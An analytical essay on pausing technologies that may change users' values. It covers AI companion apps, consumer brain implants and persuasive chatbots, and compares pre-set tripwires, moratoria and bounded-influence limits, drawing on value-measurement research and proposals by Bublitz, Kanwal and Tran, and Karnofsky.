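# Tripwires for pausing technologies that change human values

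## What a tripwire for a value-affecting technology is

A tripwire is a rule, agreed in advance, that pauses a technology when a measured sign of harm crosses a set level. A value-affecting technology is one whose use can change what its users want, care about or judge to be good. Brain implants, enhancement drugs and persuasive AI are the main candidates. No established literature on tripwires for such technologies exists under that name. The word comes from AI safety, where *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses it for dangerous capabilities that should oblige a developer to take precautions. Most of the evidence on how values change comes from psychologists who were not studying tripwires.

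Suppose the operator of an AI companion app, which offers a simulated friend or partner to talk to, publicly promises to run a monthly survey. The survey will cover a random sample of people who have used the app for at least three months. If more than 3 percent of them report both that they have tried and failed to cut down and that they feel distress when they cannot log in, the operator will stop enrolling new users. This invented example shows what a tripwire consists of.

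The indicator is what someone measures, here the share of users who report both things. The threshold is the level at which the pause begins, here 3 percent. The action is a pause on new accounts. Existing users keep theirs, which is probably wise, because locking out people who are distressed when they cannot log in would cause the harm the rule is meant to limit.

The operator has left out two further parts. One is the trigger holder, the person or body with the authority to declare the threshold crossed and order the pause. If nobody is named, the decision stays with a company that loses money by pausing. The other is the release condition, which is what somebody must show before the pause ends. A condition such as "below 2 percent for six months" could go unmet even if no individual has become more dependent. Once enrolment closes, the least attached users will leave without being replaced,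 so the share of dependent users can rise. A better release condition would be based on tracking the same people over time.

Operators already measure something like this. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of the chatbot's users in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. In a service with 100 million weekly users, that would be 150,000 people. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, but it announced no threshold at which it would pause anything. It also warned that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, because its methods are still changing. Such changes are normal in research, but they make a tripwire ineffective, because an operator that can redefine dependence after seeing the result can keep the figure below the threshold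 for as long as it likes.

### Bans and moratoria

A ban forbids a product until somebody repeals it. It needs no indicator and has no release condition. A moratorium temporarily halts a whole class of work or products, whether or not an indicator set it off. For example, a legislature might stop all companion apps for two years while researchers study them. A tripwire lets people keep using a product while nobody knows whether it does harm, whereas a ban or a moratorium does not. How well a tripwire protects them therefore depends on how well its indicator measures the harm.

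Real rules mix these devices. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes China's measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026. The measures ban providers from offering minors a virtual partner or family member. Providers must file a safety assessment on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, which is a numerical threshold, but one based on users rather than harm. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display reminders that the companion is an AI. This action is triggered by an indicator of harm, but it is very mild and applies only to that user. Regulators can suspend new registrations, as in the invented promise, but they do so to penalise a breach of the rules. A provider that discovers "major safety risks" must respond,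 for instance by suspending the service, but the rules give no figure for when a risk is major. The measures contain nearly every part of a tripwire, but they don't link a measurement of dependence across all users to a pause.

### Three families of technology

Neurotechnology acts directly on the nervous system. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to the brain, most often to control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. If the current also reaches circuits involved in reward and motivation, it could change how strongly the patient wants things without giving the patient any reason for the change.

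Enhancement is the use of drugs or other interventions to improve on normal functioning. For example, some healthy students take methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention deficit disorder, to study longer. Its immediate effect is on effort and attention, and any effect on values would probably be indirect. A person who finds long hours easier may choose a more demanding career, and working in it may lead her to care more about achievement. This is a conjecture, but it fits what longitudinal studies suggest about the link between social roles and values.

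AI persuasion works through language. A chatbot can argue for a position, or it can influence a user by choosing which considerations to raise. Companion apps also count, even if they never argue for anything, because a simulated friend who always has time can change what the user expects from friendship. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes the general mechanism. Tools make some actions easy and others hard, and people learn what they want partly by acting, so a tool that changes which actions are easy will, over time, change what people want. The paper is about AI systems, but it draws on older work about tools of every kind.

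### From momentary wants to lasting values

"What people want" covers several things that change at very different speeds. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants to practical goals, identity commitments and abstract values, and they point out that these layers can conflict in one person at one moment. A slightly different division is more useful for tripwires.

Suppose a woman has used the companion app for a year. At midnight she would rather keep chatting than sleep, which is a momentary want. She thinks friendship with a machine is nothing to be ashamed of, which is an attitude, a view of one particular issue. Her answers to a values questionnaire tonight would show how much weight she gives to pleasure compared with, say, helping her family. Those weights are her value priorities. Her lasting values, which underlie tonight's answers, are the order in which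 she has ranked such things for most of her adult life.

The operator's survey measures wants that users cannot control. The indicator could cross 3 percent without anyone's lasting values changing, and the woman's values could change without her showing any sign of dependence. So the promise guards against one possible harm of a value-affecting technology, but the indicator is at best a rough proxy for a change in values.

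Measuring values themselves requires a theory of what they are, and the most widely used one comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) was written for the designers of the European Social Survey, who wanted to compare populations rather than decide when to pause a technology. It defines values as desirable goals that vary in importance, apply across situations and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. A value such as honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns a specific object or situation.

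Schwartz warns against inferring values from attitudes, citing a popular survey by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. The survey classified people as "materialist" or "postmaterialist" by asking which goals their country should pursue. When other researchers replaced the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each class changed substantially. The jobs option produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices option produced more when inflation was high. A recession could therefore set off a tripwire built on such questions even if people's values hadn't changed.

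Schwartz's scheme arranges ten basic values in a circle. In order, they are self-direction (independent thought and action), universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people close to oneself), conformity and tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, and stimulation, which is next to self-direction. Neighbouring values express compatible motives, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, seeking success for oneself often gets in the way of helping others. The ten values fall into four broader groups, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz reports that this structure appears in samples from 67 nations, but the fit varies, and *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes the results of validation studies in China as inconsistent.

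Respondents to his Portrait Values Questionnaire read short descriptions of people, such as "Being very successful is important to her. She likes to impress other people", and answer "How much like you is this person?" on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The questionnaire never mentions values. The version he proposed for the survey has 21 portraits and takes about five or six minutes. A later revision, the PVQ-RR, has 57 portraits and divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

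Some people answer "like me" to nearly everything, so researchers commonly subtract each person's average answer from their score on each value. Someone who scores 6 on self-direction with an average of 5 gets +1, as does someone who scores 4 with an average of 3. The adjusted score measures how much weight a person gives a value relative to their other values, which is what guides choices between competing goals. But when one adjusted score rises, others must fall. This matters if the questionnaire is used as an indicator, because a population that appears to care less about benevolence may care about it as much as before and have come to care more about something else.

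An experiment with chatbots shows why value priorities and lasting values need separate names. (Schwartz himself speaks of "value priorities" for both.) Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others. After each one, the participants answered a different third of the PVQ-RR. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under instructions that forbade the chatbot to recommend anything or to advocate any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma. The outcome was a single number, computed from the centred scores:

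(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

The multipliers are the numbers of portraits in each group. A score of zero means equal weight on personal and social concerns, and a positive score means more weight on personal ones. People who had talked to a chatbot moved 0.31 to 0.43 points toward the personal side compared with the readers, mostly through self-enhancement. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had shrunk to near zero. The session typically took about half an hour.

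So the conversation changed value priorities, but there is no sign that it changed lasting values. A half-hour study cannot show whether a year of daily use, with small nudges in one direction, would add up to a lasting change. Rahman and colleagues also cite an earlier intervention that deliberately targeted values, and researchers could still detect its effects four weeks after a single 30-minute session.

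### Why lasting values normally take years to move

The best measurements of value change come from panels that question the same people repeatedly. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and compared how each person ranked nine values at the start and end. The average correlation between a person's two rankings was 0.61, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was lowest among Millennials, at 0.48, and highest among Baby Boomers, at 0.64.

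Their other figures suggest that the true stability is higher than this. For each value, Leijen and colleagues also checked whether the same people rated it highly in later surveys. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. If the changes between consecutive surveys had all been real and independent of each other, the correlation after six such intervals would have been about 0.02. Most of the apparent change between surveys must therefore be error or passing mood, while people's actual values change slowly.

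Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, object that Leijen and colleagues kept only people who answered every survey, who may be unusual. In a far larger sample of 10,860 adults from the same panel, they still found that values change in adulthood, more so at younger ages. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, similarly found in German panels that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life.

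Schwartz explains the slow drift by tracing values to two sources. The first is needs and inborn temperament, which limit what a society can teach its members to care about. The second is social experience, much of which comes from things that seldom change, such as a person's education and occupation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu add that adults invest in their roles as parents or workers, and everyday life in those roles then reinforces the matching values. Migration, the birth of a child or an economic crisis can speed up the drift. Still, ordinary life rarely changes lasting values within months, so a technology that did would be unusual.

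### Why fix the rule in advance

Momentary wants and value priorities respond quickly to a new product, but they fluctuate so much that a single measurement means little. Most people would worry about changes in lasting values, which may take years to show clearly, and by then the product has had years to become established.

If the companion app is paused in its first month, the operator loses a few thousand sign-ups. Three years later, the operator has staff, investors and competitors, and many users plan their evenings around the app. All of them have a reason to argue for a higher threshold. They also know the current reading, so they can propose a figure just above it.

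Users' opinions are an uncertain safeguard. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's ratings of the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities had moved, so satisfaction surveys would have missed the effect. If the change lasts, users may come to judge it by the values the technology gave them. A threshold chosen before launch may well be a poor one, because the people who chose it knew little about the product. But they had not yet grown attached to the product, and they did not know whether the reading would cross the threshold.

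## The case for a moratorium until effects on the mind are understood

A threshold chosen before launch still lets the launch go ahead. Someone has to be harmed before the indicator can move, and with a brain implant, the pause that follows protects only people who have not yet had the operation. Suppose a company has 10,000 users of a consumer implant at the end of its first year, and the number doubles every year after that. If researchers must follow those first users for three years to tell a lasting change in values from a passing mood, 80,000 people will have the implant when the first clear result arrives. Removing it means more surgery and may cause other problems. heise online's *Brain-Computer Interface* mentions a patient who grew strongly attached to her implant and felt a massive sense of loss after its removal.

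In *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should not sell implants to healthy people for convenience or enhancement until a Mental Impact Assessment, a systematic test for adverse effects on the mind, exists and the wider ethical questions have answers. Companies would then have to put every such device through the Assessment before selling it. The researchers also want to ban implantable consumer devices for children, whose brains are still developing. The abstract states this ban without exceptions, while the body of the paper extends it to non-medical neurodevices generally but exempts any shown to be largely risk-free.

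The paper is about harm to the mind in general, not values specifically. But one of the six, Kellmeyer (2026), counts values and preferences as part of a person's identity in *Mentale Integrität und Vulnerabilität als ethische Herausforderungen bei Neurotechnologien*, his slides for a hearing of the German Ethics Council. He warns there that neurotechnology might change preferences as well as functions such as memory.

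The market that the moratorium would close barely exists yet. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had put its device in 21 people by the end of January 2026, according to heise online. Its trials enrol people with disabilities, but the company says it aims to move on to the general population. Bublitz and colleagues accept that people may doubt whether this is technically feasible, but they argue that ethical and legal assessments should start from what the company openly says its devices are for.

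### A route around the senses

Some brain–computer interfaces only read brain activity, for instance to let a paralysed person move a cursor, while others also "write" to the brain by stimulating it. Bublitz and colleagues worry most about writing. A person who reads an advertisement can look away, doubt it or laugh at it. Current from an electrode bypasses the senses and the processes that normally filter sensory input, so the user has much less control over it, if any. Companies also promise to increase the flow of signals in both directions by orders of magnitude.

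Reading brain signals raises a different problem, because they are mostly outside a person's control and may reflect processes she isn't conscious of. A company could use them to learn what keeps her engaged, as app designers already do with clicks. A closed-loop device, which adjusts its stimulation to the brain activity it detects, could then act on what the company learned without her deciding anything.

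At the Ethics Council's hearing, transcribed in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Neue Neurotechnologien* (2026), Bublitz addressed the obvious objection that all thinking is influenced by something. He said that nobody wants cognitively isolated people, but that influences differ in kind. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he suggested that communication does not intrude on freedom of thought as long as it avoids physical coercion and other methods that fail to respect the listener as an independent thinker.

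This answer works well for implants but much less well for chatbots, which persuade with words. Bublitz seems to see the difference. In a keynote summarised in Open Knowledge Foundation's *Freedom of thought in the age of neurotechnology* (2026), he said that language models could make people better thinkers or tempt them to hand over their thinking. He thought that neurotechnology able to alter a person's thoughts could dissolve the idea of thinking for oneself. The argument also doesn't apply to implants that only read brain activity. The moratorium covers those too, so the case for including them has to rest on privacy and on the use of brain data to keep people hooked.

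### Choosing without information

Nobody knows much about how years of non-medical brain stimulation affect the mind. Bublitz and colleagues point out that side effects vary with the type of stimulation, its settings and its location, and that results from weaker devices worn outside the skull may not carry over to implants. Results from patients may not carry over to consumers, who might run the device all day without a doctor's supervision. Even the medical evidence is hard to use. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (2025), a review of why people have implants removed, describes anecdotal reports of depersonalisation and suicidality that are difficult to compare because there are no common standards.

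Bublitz and colleagues answer the liberal objection that adults may take their own risks by arguing that this kind of uncertainty undermines informed choice. A buyer who can weigh a 2 percent risk of infection still cannot weigh a change in her motivation that nobody has looked for.

I would be too quick, however, to infer that people can never consent to the unknown.

Volunteers in early drug trials regularly agree to effects that are not fully understood, with an ethics committee and doctors looking after them. A consumer buying an implant would lack that protection. Uncertainty about the effects is therefore a good argument for controlled trials before sale, but a weaker argument that nobody could validly agree to an implant.

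Competition is the other threat to free choice. If some lawyers or programmers get faster with an implant, their colleagues may feel they have to follow, as athletes do where doping is common. Bublitz and colleagues think regulators should stop people from damaging themselves to keep up, but they don't settle where to draw the line.

### Smartphones and lawsuits

Bublitz and colleagues use the smartphone as a cautionary example. After many years of mass use, researchers still disagree about how particular apps affect attention and other cognitive functions, partly because there are too few large, high-quality studies that follow people over time. Schools still argue about how pupils should use phones. This uncertainty did not slow adoption. Digital technologies tend to spread into parts of life where nobody needed them at first, and to acquire functions beyond their original purpose. Once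 that has happened, restrictions face enormous resistance. In Germany, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2026) records that the council issued a statement on protecting children online only in June 2026, after the president of parliament had asked it to consider a social media ban.

They concede that a device requiring brain surgery won't spread as quickly as phones did. This helps defenders of tripwires, because slower uptake gives an indicator more time to work. A harder problem is that if years of use by enormous numbers of people have not settled what phones do to minds, a test on a few hundred volunteers may not settle it for implants. The authors would presumably answer that nobody ran the right studies on phones. That is partly fair, but they also say that some effects depend on how users interact with one another and become visible only at scale.

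One alternative to a moratorium is to rely on lawsuits. School boards in Ontario, for example, are suing social media companies, alleging that they negligently designed their platforms for compulsive use and rewired how children think, behave and learn. Bublitz and colleagues object that such cases take years, are expensive for the people harmed and may leave them with the burden of proof. Above all, a lawsuit can begin only after the damage is done, possibly to millions of users.

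### The right to mental integrity

These arguments alone would support a cautious policy, but Bublitz and colleagues also claim that states have a duty to act, because three human rights protect the mind. The right to privacy covers brain data and whatever others can infer from them. The right to health includes mental health. The right to mental integrity, found in the American Convention on Human Rights and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, protects the mind against undesirable interference. Bublitz and colleagues admit that the exact scope of this last right is unsettled, but think it likely protects against a barrage of stimuli that a person can barely control.

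For changes in values, the right to mental integrity matters most. A woman whose implant leaves her caring more about achievement and less about her family has lost no private data, and she isn't ill. It is doubtful whether the right covers her case. Bublitz told the hearing that mental-integrity rights could be interpreted to cover interventions that don't damage health, but that this is not yet established law.

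Kellmeyer defines mental integrity as protection especially against interference that is unjustified, manipulative or without consent. Someone who buys an implant has consented, so anyone who defends a moratorium on these grounds must show either that she knew too little for her consent to count or that the device manipulates her. The case therefore depends heavily on the earlier claim about informed choice.

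Philosophers also dispute whether anyone needs a right to mental integrity. Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* answers two objections from Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel: that familiar rights already provide enough protection, and that the right would demand too much, since people are generally free to influence and interpret one another's minds. Without this right, unknown risks to mental health could still justify a moratorium, but there would be less reason to apply it to healthy people whose values shift.

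### What the Assessment would test

Testers would look for adverse mental effects, including subtle effects on thought and emotion, under several realistic patterns of use. Bublitz and colleagues consider ordinary clinical trials too narrow for this. They want studies of subjective experience, mental functioning and behaviour, and recommend phenomenological interviews, in which researchers ask people to describe an experience in detail. Patients who already have implants could be an invaluable source. Academics, clinicians, regulators and companies would work out the details together.

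In an interview, unlike a questionnaire, a user can report a change that no researcher thought to ask about, but only if she notices it. The paper doesn't explain how testers would find a change in values that feels to the user like her own development, or how they would decide whether it was adverse.

Kellmeyer has since sketched what an Assessment might look like. An assessor would establish the context (medical, research or consumer), check for red flags such as manipulative use, and score the device from 0 to 3 on each of several dimensions. The total determines a risk class:

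| Score | Mental relevance or risk | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Low | Consent, data protection, basic monitoring |
| 6–10 | Moderate | Ethics or conformity review, supervision, limits on advertising claims |
| 11–16 | High, or a vulnerable target group | Independent assessment, oversight, register, follow-up |
| 17 or more, or a red flag | Unacceptable or not yet controllable | Ban, with narrow research or clinical exceptions |

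Devices for minors, people with limited capacity to consent, and people in great distress get at least two extra points, or go into at least the third class if the use is non-medical.

Kellmeyer called this a draft and told the hearing that the criteria were still to be defined, so the figure of 17 doesn't mean much yet. To reach it, a device would need nearly the maximum score on every dimension if there were six, but an average of about 1.4 if there were twelve. Adding up the scores can also hide a large change in a single dimension. An implant that drastically altered what its users cared about, and did nothing else, could score 3 and be placed in the lowest class unless it triggered a red flag. A separate limit for each dimension would fix that.

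The moratorium's supporters want devices monitored after release as well as tested before it. Bublitz and colleagues want this monitoring to catch effects that emerge only with many users or long use, and Kellmeyer adds a reporting register and rapid measures against misuse. Their approach therefore also needs an indicator once devices are on sale, but they set no level at which sales would stop again.

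### When the moratorium would end

Bublitz and colleagues would keep the moratorium until experts have worked out the Assessment and tested it empirically, researchers better understand the devices' effects on individuals and society, and regulators have rules and institutions that can enforce them. Before lifting it, they would also want answers to some "thorny questions," including whether a company can own an implant that has become part of somebody's body and whether healthy people should merge with AI systems at all.

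These are loose release conditions. An opponent of implants could always say that the effects are not yet well enough understood, and a manufacturer could say that they are. The authors call the conditions challenging, expect the Assessment to take years, and invite discussion of the criteria instead of fixing them. That is reasonable in a short first proposal, but it leaves the moratorium open to a problem the authors themselves raise, which is that such pauses can freeze the status quo without making progress on the concerns behind them.

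A moratorium also risks circularity if the effects of consumer use can be understood only by studying consumers. The proposal partly avoids this because it restricts placing devices on the market but not medical research. Controlled trials with healthy volunteers could supply some of the missing evidence, if ethics committees approved them and someone funded them. Bublitz and colleagues warn that small firms might drop out and leave a monopoly if companies had to bear the whole cost, so they suggest public funding with mandatory open publication.

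### What the moratorium would cost

They acknowledge that moratoria have a mixed track record and that some have unduly hampered innovation. They reply that society has no pressing need for non-medical implants, while the risks are serious. Non-medical devices are still peripheral to the field, so a pause would sacrifice little, and a scandal involving them could set back medical implants as well. This argument is persuasive as long as implants have no compelling uses for healthy people. If a safe implant turned out to improve memory, each year of delay would be a much greater loss, and they accept that the situation could change quickly.

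No scholar appears to have published a reply to the paper. Marcello Ienca, an ethicist at the Technical University of Munich, came closest to proposing an alternative at the German hearing. He would restrict non-medical neurotechnology by default and permit an application only if it meets a demonstrable and legitimate need, no less-intrusive alternative exists, and an independent body has assessed its effects on human rights and data protection. His test has no end date, and for a gaming device the first condition could be harder to meet than the requirement of a completed Assessment.

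Ienca also discusses devices that the moratorium would not cover. He expects neurotechnology to become widespread through everyday gadgets, and noted that Apple has patented brain-signal sensors for its earphones. At the same hearing, Laura Bernáez Timón of the think tank Centre for Future Generations reported that there were about 150 consumer neurotechnology companies worldwide, up from 40 a decade earlier. Roughly 64 percent of them use electroencephalography (EEG), which usually records brain signals through the scalp. Bublitz and colleagues defend limiting the moratorium to implants as a practical choice, since implants tend to be more powerful, and say that regulators might extend the Assessment to other digital technologies. However, it is too late to assess chatbots and companion apps before release, because millions of people already use them.

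## The case for limits set in advance and triggered by measurement

Chatbots and companion apps already influence what people value, and a rule for them has to deal with that. One proposal is to allow a technology to influence people's values up to a stated limit, and to halt it if measurements show that it has exceeded that limit. Kanwal and Tran supply much of the reasoning and mathematics for such a limit, although they wrote about how to design AI systems rather than when to pause them.

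They hold that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". Acting on a preference can change it, as when people choose between two options and then come to value the chosen one more. Even asking about preferences can change the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the two figures are equivalent. Since every tool makes some actions easier than others, nobody can design an app with no influence. Without the app, its users would spend the time with television, advertisers or friends, which would influence them too.

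Much influence on people's values is welcome. Schools try to make children fairer and more tolerant, and health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. A rule halting everything that changes what people want would halt these too.

Kanwal and Tran say the worry is large or rapid shifts driven mainly by the system, especially if they leave the person worse off. A defender of limits can go further and argue that size and speed are the right things to regulate. A regulator who forbade only changes for the worse would have to decide which values are worse, and people disagree about that. Limiting size and speed avoids the question. Someone whose values change slowly also has time to notice, to talk to friends who don't use the product, and to stop. The drawback is that the limit applies equally to a user who becomes kinder and one who becomes crueller. This would be a serious defect in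 a permanent ban, but it is easier to accept in a rule that only pauses a product while people find out what is happening.

### The bounded-influence constraint

Kanwal and Tran describe a person and an AI system that interact in steps, numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to T. A step could be a conversation or a month. The symbol θₜ stands for the person's preferences at step t, including every layer from passing wants to abstract values. A policy, π, is the rule by which the system chooses what to do. The baseline policy, π₀, is whatever the system's conduct is to be compared with, such as doing nothing. The preference divergence at step t is then

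Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

Here E[θₜ | π] is the person's expected preference state under the policy π, meaning the average over all possible outcomes. The distance measure d can be ordinary straight-line distance if preferences are a list of numbers. So Δ(t) is how far the system has moved the person, by step t, from where we would otherwise expect her to be.

A policy is admissible only if it satisfies two conditions:

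Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δmax at every step t

B is the budget for cumulative influence, and δmax is the maximum shift permitted in a single step. Kanwal and Tran intend δmax to limit the speed of change.

Suppose the woman who uses the companion app has a score from 0 to 100 for how much she cares about seeing friends in person. Because there is only one number to compare, d is the difference between two scores, ignoring its sign. Each step is a month, and T is 6. Without the app, her expected score would stay at 60. Let B be 10 points and δmax be 4 points, both invented figures.

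Here are three possible histories. In the first, an update in month 2 makes the companion far more attentive, and her expected score falls to 54. The operator withdraws the update, and the score recovers to 58 and then 60. In the second, the score falls by half a point every month. In the third, it drops to 58 in month 1 and stays there.

| Month | Burst: gap | Burst: total | Drift: gap | Drift: total | Lasting shift: gap | Lasting shift: total |
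|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 10.5 | 2 | 12 |

The burst breaks the speed limit of 4 points in month 2, with a gap of 6, but its total stops at 8, within the budget of 10. The drift's gap never exceeds 3 points, but its total passes the budget in month 6. A rule with only one of the two limits would have missed either the burst or the drift.

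The lasting shift also breaks the budget in month 6, although nothing has changed since month 1, because Δ(t) measures the gap from the baseline, not the change since the previous step. A lasting gap therefore counts again every month and will eventually exceed any fixed budget. A gap of a tenth of a point would exceed this one in month 101. The total also depends on how often someone measures. With weekly steps, a lasting gap of 2 points would add up to about 52 in half a year instead of 12. A value for B is therefore meaningful only when the length of a step and the period it covers are also fixed.

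For the same reason, δmax isn't really a speed limit. A drop of 3.9 points in a single month would pass, but the slow drift would fail in month 9, when the gap reached 4.5. An easy fix is to compare each month's gap with the previous month's. A limit of 1 point a month would then catch the burst and the sudden lasting shift but let the drift through.

### From a constraint to a tripwire

The constraint sorts policies into admissible and inadmissible ones, but the paper does not describe a pause. To turn the constraint into a tripwire, a trigger holder would have to keep a running total of distances and order a pause when it passed B. Because distances are never negative, the total can never fall, so the pause could not be lifted by waiting for the total to drop back under budget. The release condition could instead depend on the current gap, which in the burst case had closed by month 4.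 Another option is to grant a new budget each year, but a product could then use all of it every year.

Averages could also hide the app's effects. If the app moved half its users up by 10 points and the other half down by 10, the average score wouldn't change. The same would be true if everyone's score converged on the average, so preference homogenization could go unnoticed. An operator would have to estimate the gap separately for different kinds of user before combining the results.

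These difficulties are unsurprising in a workshop sketch. The paper reports no experiment and gives no values for B or δmax. Kanwal and Tran also leave open which distance to use and how to divide preferences into layers. The choice of layer matters a great deal because a rule based on momentary wants might trigger a pause every week, while one based on lasting values might need years of data. In either case, nobody can observe θₜ directly, so the system has to infer it from what people do and say.

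Bounded influence, one of the paper's five constraints, does not account for the direction of change. The other four partly make up for this. One requires that the system not increase factual errors that shape what people want, and another requires that people endorse the course of events when they look back on it. A companion app that made someone value her friends less by falsely convincing her that they disliked her would violate the constraint on factual errors, even if the change were small.

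### Choosing the baseline

Whether a technology exceeds a limit depends as much on the baseline as on the limit itself. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may be the right baseline in some contexts, but that in education it might be a human tutor. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics would be 40 out of 100 without any tutor, 55 with a human tutor and 56 with an AI tutor. The AI tutor's effect is then 16 points compared with no tutor, but 1 point compared with a human tutor. It would exceed a limit of 4 points under the first baseline but not the second.

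Measurement can't settle which comparison is right, because that depends on which influences a society regards as normal. Most people think it is fine for a good teacher to make a child love mathematics, so a 16-point difference from no teaching doesn't alarm them. They might feel differently if the subject were religion. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing with no intervention fails when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. By that comparison, an app that helped a gambler lose interest in gambling would look like a dangerous influence.

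Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried two baselines for measuring how online feeds shift users' preferences. The first was the user's initial preferences. They call this baseline very crude, since people change their minds all the time, and warn that a recommender built only to minimise divergence from it would act to keep users from changing. The second was how preferences would change under a random feed, which they call "natural preference shifts". In their simulation, users' preferences drifted under a random feed, so a user whose preferences stayed the same would have diverged from the second baseline but not from the first.

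Calling a random feed natural is odd, since nobody has ever lived with one. Carroll and colleagues use it as a stand-in for an ideal they cannot test, a user who could take in all the available content and fully control how her preferences developed.

A badly chosen baseline can also give a system bad incentives. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a paper on AI agents in general, describes several, including interference and offsetting. Interference means preventing changes that would have happened anyway. A companion app judged against a teenager's initial values would have an incentive to discourage her from growing up. Offsetting means the system cancels its own effects. An app that had made users more selfish could push them back by the same amount and show no divergence. A baseline of doing nothing is also hard to define. For a self-driving car, doing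 nothing could mean leaving the road, so following the road is a better baseline. For a companion app, it could mean suddenly ignoring a lonely user.

Researchers can estimate a no-technology baseline by randomly assigning some people to go without. Kanwal and Tran cite a trial from before the 2018 American election in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. But such a trial shows the effects of stopping, which may differ from the effects of never having started. Once most people use a product, people who have never used it still live among others whose values it may have changed.

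An operator who could choose the baseline after seeing the data would probably pick a rival product. If every companion app shifted its users' values in the same direction, that comparison would show no gap. A rule set in advance therefore has to specify the baseline as well as the threshold.

### What Karnofsky meant by a tripwire

Karnofsky was concerned with a different kind of danger, but his *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) sets out the general form: if an AI model has capability X, protective measures Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. The tripwire is capability X. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that users couldn't extract such advice and that terrorists couldn't steal the model. Companies had published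 the first policies along these lines in late 2023.

A good tripwire, on his account, meets five criteria. It is connected to a plausible way of causing harm. Reducing the risk could require difficult measures, since a developer could take easy ones immediately. The potential damage is very high, with at least some chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The description is specific enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. Finally, the capability might emerge fairly soon.

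Several parts of this approach also apply to values. Whoever holds the trigger can act before the threshold is reached, as developers do when they leave a buffer because their tests can't show exactly how close a model is to the threshold. Lasting values take years to measure, so the buffer would have to be large, which would mean more false alarms. Karnofsky's approach also gives researchers something specific to test for.

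Other parts don't carry over well. A developer can test whether a model knows how to make a weapon before releasing it, but a change in people's values appears only after they have used the product. Dollar figures don't help much either, because nobody knows what it costs a society when its members care less about friendship. It is also unclear what Y would be. Developers know roughly what it would take to secure a model against theft, even if they can't yet do it, but there is no standard way to make a companion app safe for its users' values.

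Karnofsky's tripwire for persuasion is the closest he comes to addressing values. A model crosses it if it dramatically increases the number of people who change their views or actions per dollar spent. To test this, experts in persuasion would design the best AI campaign they could, and researchers would randomly assign volunteers to it or to traditional methods. Crossing the tripwire would lead to a closer review, but not necessarily a pause. Karnofsky thinks the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use the model for persuasion, so that people willing to break the rules gain no advantage.

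*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that this tripwire may no longer be far away, because a chatbot is presumably cheaper than an expert. But its persuaders and their audience were strangers, and the AI's advantage may not hold over friends or doctors whom people already trust. The paper also leaves open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. If each conversation's effect fades before the next one, a speed limit may be enough without a cumulative limit.

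Karnofsky himself gives a reason to doubt that tripwires suit changes in values. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, he writes that risks that build up over many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that it may be best to notice and react to them instead of committing in advance. Changes in values would usually build up this way. A defender of tripwires could reply that a regular survey is a way of noticing, and that the commitment only settles who must react and when. This reply is fair as long as someone has thought of the right survey question.

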